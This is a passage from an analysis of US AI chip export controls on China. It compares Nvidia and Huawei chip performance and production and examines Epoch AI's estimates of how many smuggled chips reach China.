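Chips with identical TPP can also differ in value. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the standard H100 but 76 per cent more memory and 43 per cent more bandwidth. SemiAnalysis reports that the H200 produces considerably more text per second on memory-limited work, at an hourly rent similar to the H100's. The best-chip gap would be the same whichever of the two Washington allowed.

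### Price

A buyer with a fixed budget cares more about speed per dollar than about the speed of one chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the B300 provides 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20 and 2.57 times as much as the H200. Permission to sell H200s therefore doubled the TPP a restricted buyer could get for the same money, but multiplied the speed of the best chip it could buy by 6.7.

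The highest price in the paper's dataset is $55,000, which appears to be for the B300. If so, the paper's ratios imply prices of about $12,000 for the H20 and $40,000 for the H200. Matching the TPP of one B300 would take 23.6 H20s, which would cost about $284,000, or 3.54 H200s, which would cost about $141,000. At 8 bits, the gap per dollar shrinks to 3.3 times for the H20 and 1.7 times for the H200.

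The comparison with the H20 reverses for memory. At these prices, the H20 provides about 2.3 times as much memory bandwidth per dollar as the B300, while the H200 provides slightly less than the B300. A Chinese company whose work depended on memory would therefore have done better with the slower, cheaper H20 than with the H200, which replaced it as the best legal export.

These prices are rough. Nvidia doesn't usually publish official prices for such chips, large customers negotiate, and Del Sozzo and colleagues found prices for only 68 of the 102. They also leave out servers, cables, buildings and electricity, which cost more when the same work takes more chips. The American government takes 25 per cent of the value of H200s bound for China. If buyers bore the whole charge, the H200 would cost them $50,000 and the gap per dollar would be 3.2 instead of 2.57.

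A limit on the speed of each chip does little if the seller can cut a fast chip in half and charge half as much, as Nvidia considered doing for China in 2025. Its B300 consists of two large pieces of silicon in one package, which Del Sozzo and colleagues count as a single chip. The proposed chip for China, the B30A, would have had one of the two pieces and half the memory, at about half the price. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that the B30A would be more than 12 times as powerful as the H20. The best-chip gap would have been two, but the two chips would have offered almost the same performance per dollar. IFP estimated that a training cluster built from B30As would cost only about 20 per cent more than an equally capable one built from B300s.

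### The gap in late 2026

The B300 is no longer Nvidia's best chip. Nvidia announced in November 2026 that racks of its Rubin chips had shipped, and the new generation brought in $20 billion in its first quarter, according to Shilov (2026) in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. 박 (2026) reported in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* that by December Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month, or about 72,000 chips.

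Nvidia's preliminary specifications give Rubin 35,000 trillion dense operations per second at 4 bits and 17,500 trillion at 8 bits. Its TPP is 140,000 at either precision, two and a half times the B300's. The 50,000 trillion that Nvidia advertises for running models assumes sparsity, so it doesn't count toward TPP. The next table shows how the gap has grown with each generation, measured against the H20 and the H200.

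| Year | Best Nvidia chip in the US | TPP | Gap with H20 | Gap with H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | H100 | 15,832 | 6.7 | 1.0 |
| 2024 | B200 | 36,000 | 15.2 | 2.3 |
| 2025 | B300 | 56,000 | 23.6 | 3.5 |
| 2026 | Rubin | 140,000 | 59.1 | 8.8 |

With the H200 as the best legal export, the gap is now 8.8, so a figure of 3.54 is badly out of date less than a year after the policy changed. If the H20 were still the best legal export, the gap would be 59.

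Rubin also changes how much the choice of measure matters:

| Measure | B300 ÷ H20 | B300 ÷ H200 | Rubin ÷ H20 | Rubin ÷ H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP, highest at any width | 23.6 | 3.5 | 59.1 | 8.8 |
| TPP at 8 bits | 15.2 | 2.3 | 59.1 | 8.8 |
| TPP at 16 bits | 15.2 | 2.3 | 27.0 | 4.0 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.0 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| Memory size | 2.8 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The size of the gap for the B300 depended on whether one measured at 4 bits or 8, but for Rubin the 4-bit and 8-bit figures agree. Rubin's 16-bit figure is less than half as large. Anyone who rejected 4-bit figures in 2025 would now have to reject 8-bit figures as well to get a smaller gap, and 8-bit training is now common. Nvidia also lists Rubin's dense 4-bit speed as a training speed, which suggests that it expects customers to train at 4 bits too.

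The jump in memory bandwidth is more surprising. Rubin has 2.75 times as much as the B300, although bandwidth had been taking more than three years to double. The B300 had 1.7 times the H200's bandwidth and Rubin has 4.6 times, so this gap grew by a slightly larger factor than the gap in TPP. Operators limited by memory bandwidth, who had little reason to want a B300 over an H200, now have a much stronger reason to want a Rubin.

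The best chip that can be legally exported isn't necessarily Nvidia's. The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) also names AMD's MI325X, which a study confined to Nvidia chips would leave out. Rubin has 6.7 times the MI325X's TPP and 3.7 times its bandwidth.

### The assumptions behind the gap

Del Sozzo and colleagues assume that the controls are effective and that no company outside their reach develops and sells a comparable chip.

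Smuggling matters more for a best-chip gap than for a national total. The gap compares only the fastest chip on each side, so a single smuggled B300 in Shenzhen would reduce the ratio to one, even if every other Chinese laboratory had only H20s. The gap therefore cannot be used to measure a partial failure of the controls. It reflects what the rules permit, and estimating how many chips are smuggled requires other evidence.

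The second was already doubtful when they wrote. They describe the H200 as only marginally more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C, which Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate has a TPP of about 12,000. For a Chinese buyer who could get a 910C, the gap with the B300 was about 4.7, not 23.6, and the H200 decision reduced it to 3.5. The fall from 23.6 to 3.54 therefore measures how far Washington relaxed its rules, and greatly overstates how much the best hardware in China improved.

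The comparison also treats peak speed as useful speed, though Del Sozzo and colleagues acknowledge the weakness of peak figures. Nvidia calculates its figures at a clock rate that a chip can sustain only briefly before it overheats. The ratio would still be right if every chip fell short of its peak by the same proportion, but the H20 probably falls short by less. At 8 bits, it needs only 74 operations for each byte it reads from memory to keep its arithmetic units busy, while the H200 needs about 410 and the B300 about 560. Many tasks don't involve that much arithmetic per byte, so they leave the faster chips idle more of the time.

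Nvidia's projections for Rubin suggest that TPP predicts training performance better than serving performance. Nvidia expects Rubin to match the B200's training performance with a quarter as many chips, close to the 3.9-fold ratio of their TPPs. For serving one large model under a limit on waiting time, Nvidia projects that Rubin will produce ten times as much text as the B200, far more than the increase in either arithmetic or memory bandwidth would suggest. Part of the difference is because Nvidia used sparse arithmetic for Rubin and dense arithmetic for the B200. These forecasts come from the seller, so they deserve some suspicion, but a wide difference between training and serving is plausible.

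Another unstated assumption is that quantity doesn't matter, so the gap is the same whether China imports ten H200s or a million. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $40,000 a chip, that is about 60,000 H200s. A Rubin chip has 8.8 times the TPP of an H200, but Rubin shipments at the December rate carry over 30 times as much TPP per month as those sales to China. Rubin chips go to buyers in many countries, so this doesn't compare the United States with China, but it shows that the speed of the best chip is a poor guide to the supply of computing power.

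Finally, the calculation assumes that any chip the rules permit is actually sold. This was questionable even for the original gap of 23.6. IFP reports that by October 2025 the United States had approved the H20 only in limited quantities, and Chinese regulators had barred companies from buying it. Without the H20, the best Nvidia export was the L20, with a TPP of 1,912, and the gap was 29.

The H200 has had similar trouble. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the United States began to consider licences in January 2026, but the first chips reached China only in August. Each buyer was thought to be allowed up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Beijing withheld approval for large imports because it wanted its companies to depend less on American technology. AsiaOne reports that by November several large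 internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong. Nvidia then told investors that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had no current plans to resume. The best-chip gap under American rules remained 8.8, although Chinese companies could no longer order the Nvidia chip that figure is based on.

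## Chips China makes for itself

Nvidia no longer ships the H200 to China, so the obvious lawful alternative for a company there is Huawei. Del Sozzo and colleagues assume that no comparable chip exists outside US control. That was wrong for the H20 but is roughly right for Nvidia's best chips. Huawei's bigger problem is how few chips it can make.

### Huawei's chips beside Nvidia's

The Ascend 910C was Huawei's main AI chip of 2025. The 950 series followed in 2026 in two versions with the same processors. The 950PR has slower memory and went on sale early in the year, while the 950DT has faster memory and was due in the fourth quarter. The table uses the specifications for the 950 that Huawei's Eric Xu announced in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025). The specifications for the 910C come from *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman,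 2025).

| | 910C | 950PR | 950DT | H20 | H200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 12,032 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 2,368 | 15,832 | 56,000 |
| Memory size (GB) | 128 | 128 | 144 | 96 | 141 | 270 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 3,200 | 1,600 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,800 | 8,000 |
| Power (W) | 700 | – | – | 400 | 700 | 1,200 |

The 950DT matches the H20's memory bandwidth and has 3.4 times its total processing performance (TPP). It has half the H200's TPP and five-sixths of its bandwidth. Nvidia's Rubin has 17.5 times the 950DT's TPP.

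Huawei's 950 scores a third lower than its older 910C, but the drop in score overstates the decline in performance, because the 950 is faster in 8-bit floating point, the usual 8-bit format for AI. The 950 performs 1,000 trillion operations per second in that format. The 910C has no circuits for it, so it runs such work at its 16-bit speed of 752 trillion.

It takes 4.7 910Cs to match the TPP of one B300, and together they draw 2.7 times as much electricity. China can probably supply the extra power. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025), McGuire judges that China equals or surpasses the United States in power generation.

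Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its planned SuperPoD links 8,192 950DTs and would have about 6.5 times the 4-bit speed of a rack of 72 Rubins, but with 114 times as many chips. Epoch AI thinks Huawei is most competitive in large systems. It cautions that distant chips in a SuperPoD share links that may become congested, and that Huawei hasn't published the figures needed to judge how much this slows the system.

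### Software

Huawei's chips also fall further short of their advertised speed than Nvidia's do. The 910C has 76 per cent of the H100's TPP, but according to McGuire, researchers at DeepSeek found that it delivered only 60 per cent of the H100's performance.

Software is one likely reason. Developers rely on a layer of programs to divide a model's work among chips and keep each one supplied with data. In one comparison that Epoch AI cites, the same Nvidia rack produced almost five times as much text with one serving program as with another. Nvidia's layer, CUDA, had a head start of about twelve years on Huawei's, CANN. Blablová and Rahman report that developers often describe CANN as unstable and poorly documented, with frequent crashes.

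Crashes do the most damage in training, where thousands of chips must work in sync for weeks. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but returned to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers failed to get a run to finish. Crashes do less damage when a finished model is running, because each one interrupts only a few answers. Leading Chinese developers have therefore used different chips for the two tasks. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported in September that companies such as DeepSeek still trained largely on Nvidia chips and ran more of their finished models on domestic ones.

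This handicap could shrink faster than the hardware handicap. Huawei has released much of CANN's code, and the 950 has circuits that suit the style of programming used for Nvidia chips. Developers who can't get Nvidia chips also have a strong reason to find and fix CANN's faults, which is one way the controls may speed up Chinese development.

### From wafers to finished chips

Outsiders can't count Huawei's chips directly, so they estimate output by following the manufacturing steps. A factory prints many copies of a processor on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across, and cuts them apart into pieces called dies. The yield is the share of dies that work. A packaging company then joins two dies and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) into one chip, and some of these packages fail too. Whichever part runs out first sets the limit:

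chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (working dies ÷ 2) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

Published figures allow a rough estimate of 950DT output in 2026. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate in SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that SMIC's most advanced production lines can process 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. If SMIC devotes a tenth of them to Huawei's AI chips, that is 72,000 wafers a year. Each 950 die measures about 400 mm², so about 143 fit on a wafer. Blablová and Rahman give SMIC's reported yield as below 50 per cent, against 90 per cent at TSMC. An illustrative defect rate from Epoch AI implies a yield of 35 per cent for a die of this size.

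- **Dies:** 72,000 × 143 × 0.35 = 3.6 million, enough for 1.8 million chips.
- **Memory:** Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. If Huawei gets three-quarters of them, as Epoch AI assumes, and each chip takes four, they are enough for 375,000 chips.
- **Packaging:** if four-fifths of the packages work, Huawei finishes 300,000 chips. The dies would have been enough for 1.4 million.

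Memory limits production far more than dies do. SMIC would have to cut Huawei's share of its advanced wafers to about 2 per cent before dies became scarcer than memory. Epoch AI's more detailed model, which accounts for the months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip, gives 240,000 950DTs with Chinese memory. This delay matters when capacity is growing quickly. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes eight months to make, so wafers SMIC starts after April become chips the following year. Similar chips take about three months at TSMC.

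Yield also explains why Huawei might choose to make a weaker chip. Defects fall at random across a wafer, so the chance that a die has none falls exponentially as its area grows. The 910C's dies measure about 665 mm². About 80 fit on a wafer, and at the same defect rate only 18 per cent would work, giving 14 good dies per wafer, compared with 50 for the 950. A wafer can therefore produce about 3.5 times as many 950s as 910Cs, and the 950s provide 2.4 times as much TPP in total. McGuire reads the 950's lower TPP per chip as a possible sign that SMIC is struggling to make powerful chips. The arithmetic fits this reading, since a manufacturer with fewer defects would have less reason to shrink the die.

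Huawei has also found a way around the memory shortage. Epoch AI believes that the 950PR uses a slower kind of memory, closer to what phones contain, which CXMT already makes in large amounts. Huawei markets this version for recommendation systems and for reading a user's prompt, tasks that need plenty of arithmetic but less bandwidth than writing the answer. Such chips make up half of Epoch AI's estimate for 2026:

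| Chip | Memory | Number | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 327,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The last column shows each row converted by Epoch AI's method. It adds up to about 870,000, close to Epoch AI's published total of 880,000. Chips with foreign memory make up 42 per cent of the total.

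Most of that foreign memory entered China legally. Patel and colleagues calculate that Chinese companies acquired 13 million stacks, and that Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month between the announcement of the HBM controls in December 2024 and the date they took effect. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026.

Prices late in the year suggest that memory was the scarce part. A Shenzhen broker said that one unit of HBM3E, a recent type of HBM, cost about $4,000 in China, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier (Stan, 2026, *HBM smuggling*). At that price, four units would cost about $16,000, close to the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a whole 950DT. Huawei has asked some customers to find their own memory. It also raised the 950DT's price by 60 per cent, citing a tight supply of components.

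Processors may also be scarce. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over*, quote an analyst who said SMIC was running at 98 per cent of capacity. If so, more wafers for Huawei would mean fewer for its competitors or for phone makers. A processor shortage would limit the 950PR, which doesn't depend on HBM, more than the 950DT.

### The processors from TSMC

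Huawei's early production figures are a poor guide to what Chinese factories can do, because many of the dies came from Taiwan. US rules barred TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Huawei. But TSMC made dies for Sophgo, a Chinese company, and technical examination showed that they matched the dies in Huawei's Ascend 910B. TSMC halted shipments to Sophgo, reported the matter to the authorities and said it had followed the rules. According to Blablová and Rahman, TSMC was under investigation in July 2025 and could have faced a fine of more than $1 billion.

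Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC. They estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs with one die each, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs with two. Those chips contain about 2 million dies, and making them would have taken about 2.5 million if a fifth of the packages failed. TSMC could therefore have supplied the dies for every Ascend chip that Huawei shipped in both years.

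It probably didn't, because SMIC was making dies too. Patel and colleagues thought SMIC would make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs, while McGuire thinks SMIC may have made few or none of the 910Cs. Shipment figures can't settle the disagreement. The growth from 507,000 chips to 805,000 doesn't measure Chinese manufacturing, because it includes chips that combine Taiwanese dies with Korean memory. The 950 is a better test of SMIC, because Huawei had to plan for running out of TSMC dies.

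### Forecasts and results

McGuire compared Nvidia's and Huawei's published product plans and found that the best American chip was about five times as powerful as the best Chinese one in late 2025. He expected the ratio to reach seventeen by the second half of 2027. He then estimated each company's total computing power by multiplying chip performance by assumed production. In his high case, Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, but its total computing power as a share of Nvidia's falls from 5 per cent to 4 and then 2 per cent. His middle case halves Huawei's production, which leaves Huawei with 1 per cent of Nvidia's computing power in 2027.

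On numbers, Huawei seems to have beaten the middle case. Epoch AI estimates that it made 800,000 chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The second figure would require about 3 million dies, nearly twice the maximum of 1.6 million in the plan for 2026 that IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* describes. But Nvidia's chips improved so much that Huawei's share of its computing power is still just under 4 per cent. (This isn't a national compute gap. Nvidia sells to many countries, and the comparison leaves out other designers, such as Google and China's Cambricon.)

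Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips is an estimate, and the available checks on it are weak. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports Huawei's statement that customers have deployed more than 1,000 systems built from 910Cs. A thousand systems of up to 384 chips each would hold at most 384,000, well within the roughly one million 910Cs that the estimates for 2025 and 2026 imply. Huawei's expected revenue gives more reason to doubt the figure. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, which is $8,000 for each of 1.5 million chips. Either the 950PR is very cheap, Huawei keeps many chips for its own data centres, or Epoch AI's figure is too high.

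SemiAnalysis made the boldest forecast of a decline. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that without smuggling, Huawei's output would fall to about 300,000 chips in 2026. Their estimate of the amount of Chinese HBM was close, but they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models, and Huawei used such memory in half of its 2026 chips.

A forecast that Chinese chips might catch up in memory bandwidth has also not come true so far. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman observed that bandwidth was growing by 24 per cent a year in Chinese chips and 13 per cent elsewhere. They suggested that the next generation might reach parity, but warned that the HBM controls could prevent it. Nvidia's lead has since grown from 2.5 times to 5.5 times, comparing Rubin with the 950DT.

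Rubin is already 17.5 times as powerful as the 950, so the ratio of seventeen that McGuire forecast has arrived early, but it may not last until the date he gave. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei has brought forward the 960DT, its next training chip, by three quarters. *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти выйдут в начале 2027* (ServerNews, 2026) gives the new date as the first quarter of 2027 and the memory bandwidth as 9,600 gigabytes per second, more than the B300's. If the chip doubles the 950's arithmetic speed, as Xu planned, Rubin will be 8.75 times as powerful as Huawei's best. Rubin's more powerful successor has reportedly slipped to 2028, so the ratio could stay near nine for most of 2027.

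Huawei may not be able to make many 960DTs. According to Stan, Huawei has told customers that the chip will run largely on restricted memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. China could therefore do better in the best-chip comparison in 2027 without gaining much total computing power.

Most forecasts of faster growth depend on Chinese memory. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's monthly capacity for HBM to rise from 5,000 wafers at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI has worked out what this would do for Huawei if it used only Chinese HBM, by splitting Nvidia's lead into two factors:

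| | Nvidia's lead in usable HBM | Nvidia's lead in computing power per GB | Combined lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 | 2.7 | about 200 |
| 2028 | 11 | 9 | about 100 |

Nvidia's lead in memory shrinks to less than a sixth of its 2026 size, but its lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory more than triples, so its combined lead only halves. In an optimistic case for 2030, capacity for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is eighteen times its level at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 per cent of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

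Morgan Stanley analyst Charlie Chan, quoted in the Straits Times, is more hopeful about the hardware. He argues that better packaging, networking and software are narrowing the "effective gap". These improvements could make each system faster in practice, but they don't supply the missing memory, and Nvidia is improving the same things. SMIC still can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the smallest circuits, so it fits only about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as TSMC. Huawei hopes to overcome this by stacking processors on top of one another. Its first AI chip built this way is due in 2030, two years after Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship one.

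## How smuggled chips are counted

Chinese companies also obtain chips through smuggling, the hardest source to measure. Customs records don't show it, buyers don't disclose it, and American chip companies often don't know where their products end up. The most detailed estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which puts the total at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI is 90 per cent confident that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The estimate covers only chips physically moved into China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

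Every smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain and reach a user in China, so Epoch AI estimates the same flow at both points. It uses indictments and news investigations, mostly outside China, to estimate how many chips are diverted, and reporting on the grey market inside China to estimate how many are resold. It then blends the two estimates rather than adding them, so chips that appear in both sets of evidence aren't counted twice.

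### The alleged cases

The diversion estimate starts with a list of twelve alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, named after the companies Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for 252,000 of those H100-equivalents. The other ten range from six chips to about 10,000.

The evidence for these entries varies widely. In one case, a plea agreement indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China. Most of the other entries rest on allegations that no court has tested.

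Supermicro is an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. US prosecutors allege that several of its employees diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers to a foreign company that was passing them on to China. The indictment specifies only $510 million worth that arrived in China, in April and May 2025, but it alleges that most of the servers the foreign company ordered went there. Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips. It assumes that half of them were B200s, each equivalent to about two and a half H100s, which gives a total of 141,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro has said in response to earlier reports of smuggling that it follows all US export control requirements.

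In December 2026, prosecutors in New York announced new charges in the case, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment* (2026). The new defendant, Chinese executive Shuwei Shao, allegedly arranged orders on behalf of Megaspeed and of customers in China, some with ties to the Chinese military, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports that Shao and two former officials of the server maker each face three conspiracy counts. One of the former officials, Yih-Shyan Liaw, is awaiting trial.

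Megaspeed is a data-centre company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia had found the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI's entry of 50,000 chips is the difference between those figures. That difference would include any smuggled chips, but also any that were in storage, in transit or delivered after Nvidia's count. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bloomberg's finding that imports continued after Nvidia says it cut the company off. At the price per chip that Epoch AI uses for this case, $787 million would buy about 23,000 chips. If they arrived after Nvidia's count, they could explain almost half of the difference.

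Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It stands by a December 2025 statement, quoted in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), that inspections by BIS, a Malaysian ministry and Nvidia found "no evidence of any violations". The company has also hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation, according to 黃's *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (2026). In November 2026, the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026) confirmed that the company was under criminal investigation. The joint statement gives no number of missing chips, and Megaspeed is not a defendant in the case against the three people charged in December.

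Because of the new indictment, the two largest entries on the list may include some of the same chips. In April 2026, Epoch AI treated Megaspeed and the unnamed foreign company in the Supermicro indictment as separate businesses with different suppliers. *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case* (Viviani, 2026) now connects Megaspeed to the Supermicro case. The overlap could be small. Inquisitr puts Shao's part at more than 1,000 servers, or over 8,000 chips at the usual eight per server, and some of those were allegedly for other customers.

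Nvidia disputes that smuggling is a significant problem, and Lawfare summarises its position as a denial that its chips are being smuggled into China. According to China Money Network, Nvidia says the claims about Megaspeed were "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year". It has also said in the past that illicit trade would burden its business, not benefit it. None of these statements estimates how many chips are smuggled. A complete denial is hard to reconcile with the plea agreement, or with the government's charges against seventeen people in six investigations involving chips worth billions of dollars. Nvidia could still be right that some of the largest allegations are exaggerated.

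### Dividing by the detection rate

Epoch AI first reduces the list to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers arrived. For Megaspeed, it allows for anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 missing chips. It then applies a general discount for inaccurate reporting, assuming a median accuracy of 80 per cent.

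Prosecutors and journalists uncover only some diverted chips, so the next step is to divide the number of known chips by the detection rate, the share of diverted chips that they uncover. If they uncover a quarter of the chips, the total is four times the known number. Epoch AI uses a median rate of about 25 per cent and a range from 10 to 80 per cent, although one of its notes gives the upper end as 60.

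A simplified version of the calculation uses the midpoint of each range:

- **Supermicro:** 141,000 × 0.75 = about 106,000
- **Megaspeed:** 111,000 × 0.5 = about 55,000
- **Other cases:** about 30,000
- **After the discount for inaccurate reporting:** 191,000 × 0.8 = about 153,000 H100-equivalents

The table divides this figure, and the undiscounted list, by three detection rates.

| Detection rate | Every allegation accepted in full | Allegations discounted |
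|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,820,000 | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 1,130,000 | 610,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

The right-hand column's figure of 610,000 is close to Epoch AI's published diversion estimate, which has a median of 530,000 and a 90 per cent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The published median is a little lower, probably because Epoch AI's model discounts the cases somewhat more heavily than these midpoints do. The simplest calculation, 282,000 divided by a quarter, gives 1.13 million, and the discounts explain most of the difference between that and the published figures.

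The table also shows why the interval extends much further upward than downward. Lowering the detection rate from 25 to 10 per cent adds about 920,000 H100-equivalents, while raising it to 80 per cent removes only 420,000.

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, so Epoch AI bases its median estimate on other crimes, citing detection rates of 25 per cent for tax evasion and 33 per cent for corporate fraud. It argues that these are better comparisons than drug smuggling because chip diversion involves financial fraud and because catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier sales. The reasoning is sensible, but it is still an analogy, and the assumed detection rate determines whether the estimated total is a few hundred thousand or well over a million.

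Dividing by a fixed rate also gives large cases a lot of influence over the total. Each H100-equivalent left after the case-specific discount adds 3.2 to the total (0.8 ÷ 0.25), so the Supermicro case contributes about 340,000 of the 610,000 in the simplified calculation. The total would fall to about 430,000 if all of Megaspeed's missing chips were accounted for or already included in the Supermicro case, and rise to about 790,000 if they had all gone to China separately from that case.

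A big discovery may not justify raising the estimate this much. Investigators who uncover a very large operation may have found most of the smuggled chips, which would mean the detection rate was higher than expected. Large operations probably also leave more traces than small ones, so the share of chips that investigators discover could be higher than the share of smugglers they catch. Detection rates borrowed from tax evasion don't establish which share to use.

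Delays in disclosure, by contrast, can make the count too low. BIS put a hold on shipments to the company in the Supermicro case long before the public learned of the allegations, and other cases from 2025 may still be secret. The government may also have missed some leads. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports about Megaspeed, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026).

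### Counting sellers in China

The resale estimate avoids the detection rate altogether. Selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal in China, so sellers advertise openly and reporters can find them. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year, then scales the result up for chips that bypass these sellers:

smuggled chips = sellers × chips per seller ÷ share sold through sellers

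Most of the inputs come from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In July 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors online and contacted 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist found a similar number in their own searches. They reasoned that the true number could be half or double that, because some sellers may have no real stock or may run several shops, while others don't advertise, so their range for 2024 is 38 to 150 sellers. Epoch AI widens the range to between 20 and 200 for 2025, when there was less reporting on the number of sellers.

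Most of the uncertainty in the count comes from how many chips each seller sells. The estimate ranges from 204 to 12,000 chips a year, based on news reports that describe some sellers with dozens of chips and others handling thousands in a single deal. The top of this range is 59 times the bottom, compared with only four times for the number of sellers in 2024.

Both ranges are multiplicative, so their natural midpoints are the geometric means, about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips per seller. Multiplying them gives 118,000 chips for 2024. Epoch AI assumes that 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, with a range of 57 to 96 per cent, which brings the total to about 144,000. Even at 57 per cent, the total would be only about 207,000, a far smaller adjustment than the fourfold one for undetected diversion.

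That calculation uses the typical volume for every seller. In a market like this, a few sellers are much larger than the rest and pull up the average. If volumes follow a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the typical seller moves 1,560 chips a year but the average is about 2,700. Seventy-five sellers would then move about 200,000 chips a year.

Analysts have to decide how closely to link sellers' volumes in their model. If the model draws one average volume for all sellers, a high draw makes the whole market very large, and the range of results is unrealistically wide. If it draws each seller's volume independently, high and low draws cancel out and the range is too narrow. Epoch AI combines the two approaches by giving each seller its own random variation on top of one shared by the whole market.

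For the months in 2025 when Nvidia couldn't sell the H20 in China, Epoch AI allows for individual sellers moving as many as 40,000 chips a year. The Financial Times reported that smugglers sold more than $1 billion worth of AI chips between April and July, nearly $400 million of it through a single seller. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents. A full year at that rate would come to roughly 176,000 H100-equivalents, well below Epoch AI's median of 480,000 for 2025. The newspaper described its figure as a minimum, so the two may be consistent, but much of Epoch AI's estimate goes beyond the sales that reporters have found.

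### Blending the two estimates

Both estimates come from Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each uncertain input from its assumed range, calculates a total, and repeats the process many thousands of times. One run might use a detection rate of 14 per cent and assume that Megaspeed's missing chips mostly have an innocent explanation, while another might use a rate of 50 per cent and assume that all the allegations are true. The median is the middle result, and 90 per cent of the results fall inside the published interval.

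| | Median H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

Epoch AI combines the estimates by taking weighted averages of the draws, with more weight on the diversion estimate because indictments give specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000, which is higher than a weighted average of the two medians would be (less than 615,000).

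A small example shows why. Suppose that each estimate has three equally likely results: 200,000, 600,000 and 1.6 million. Averaging one independent draw from each gives nine equally likely combinations:

200,000, 400,000, 400,000, 600,000, 900,000, 900,000, 1.1 million, 1.1 million, 1.6 million

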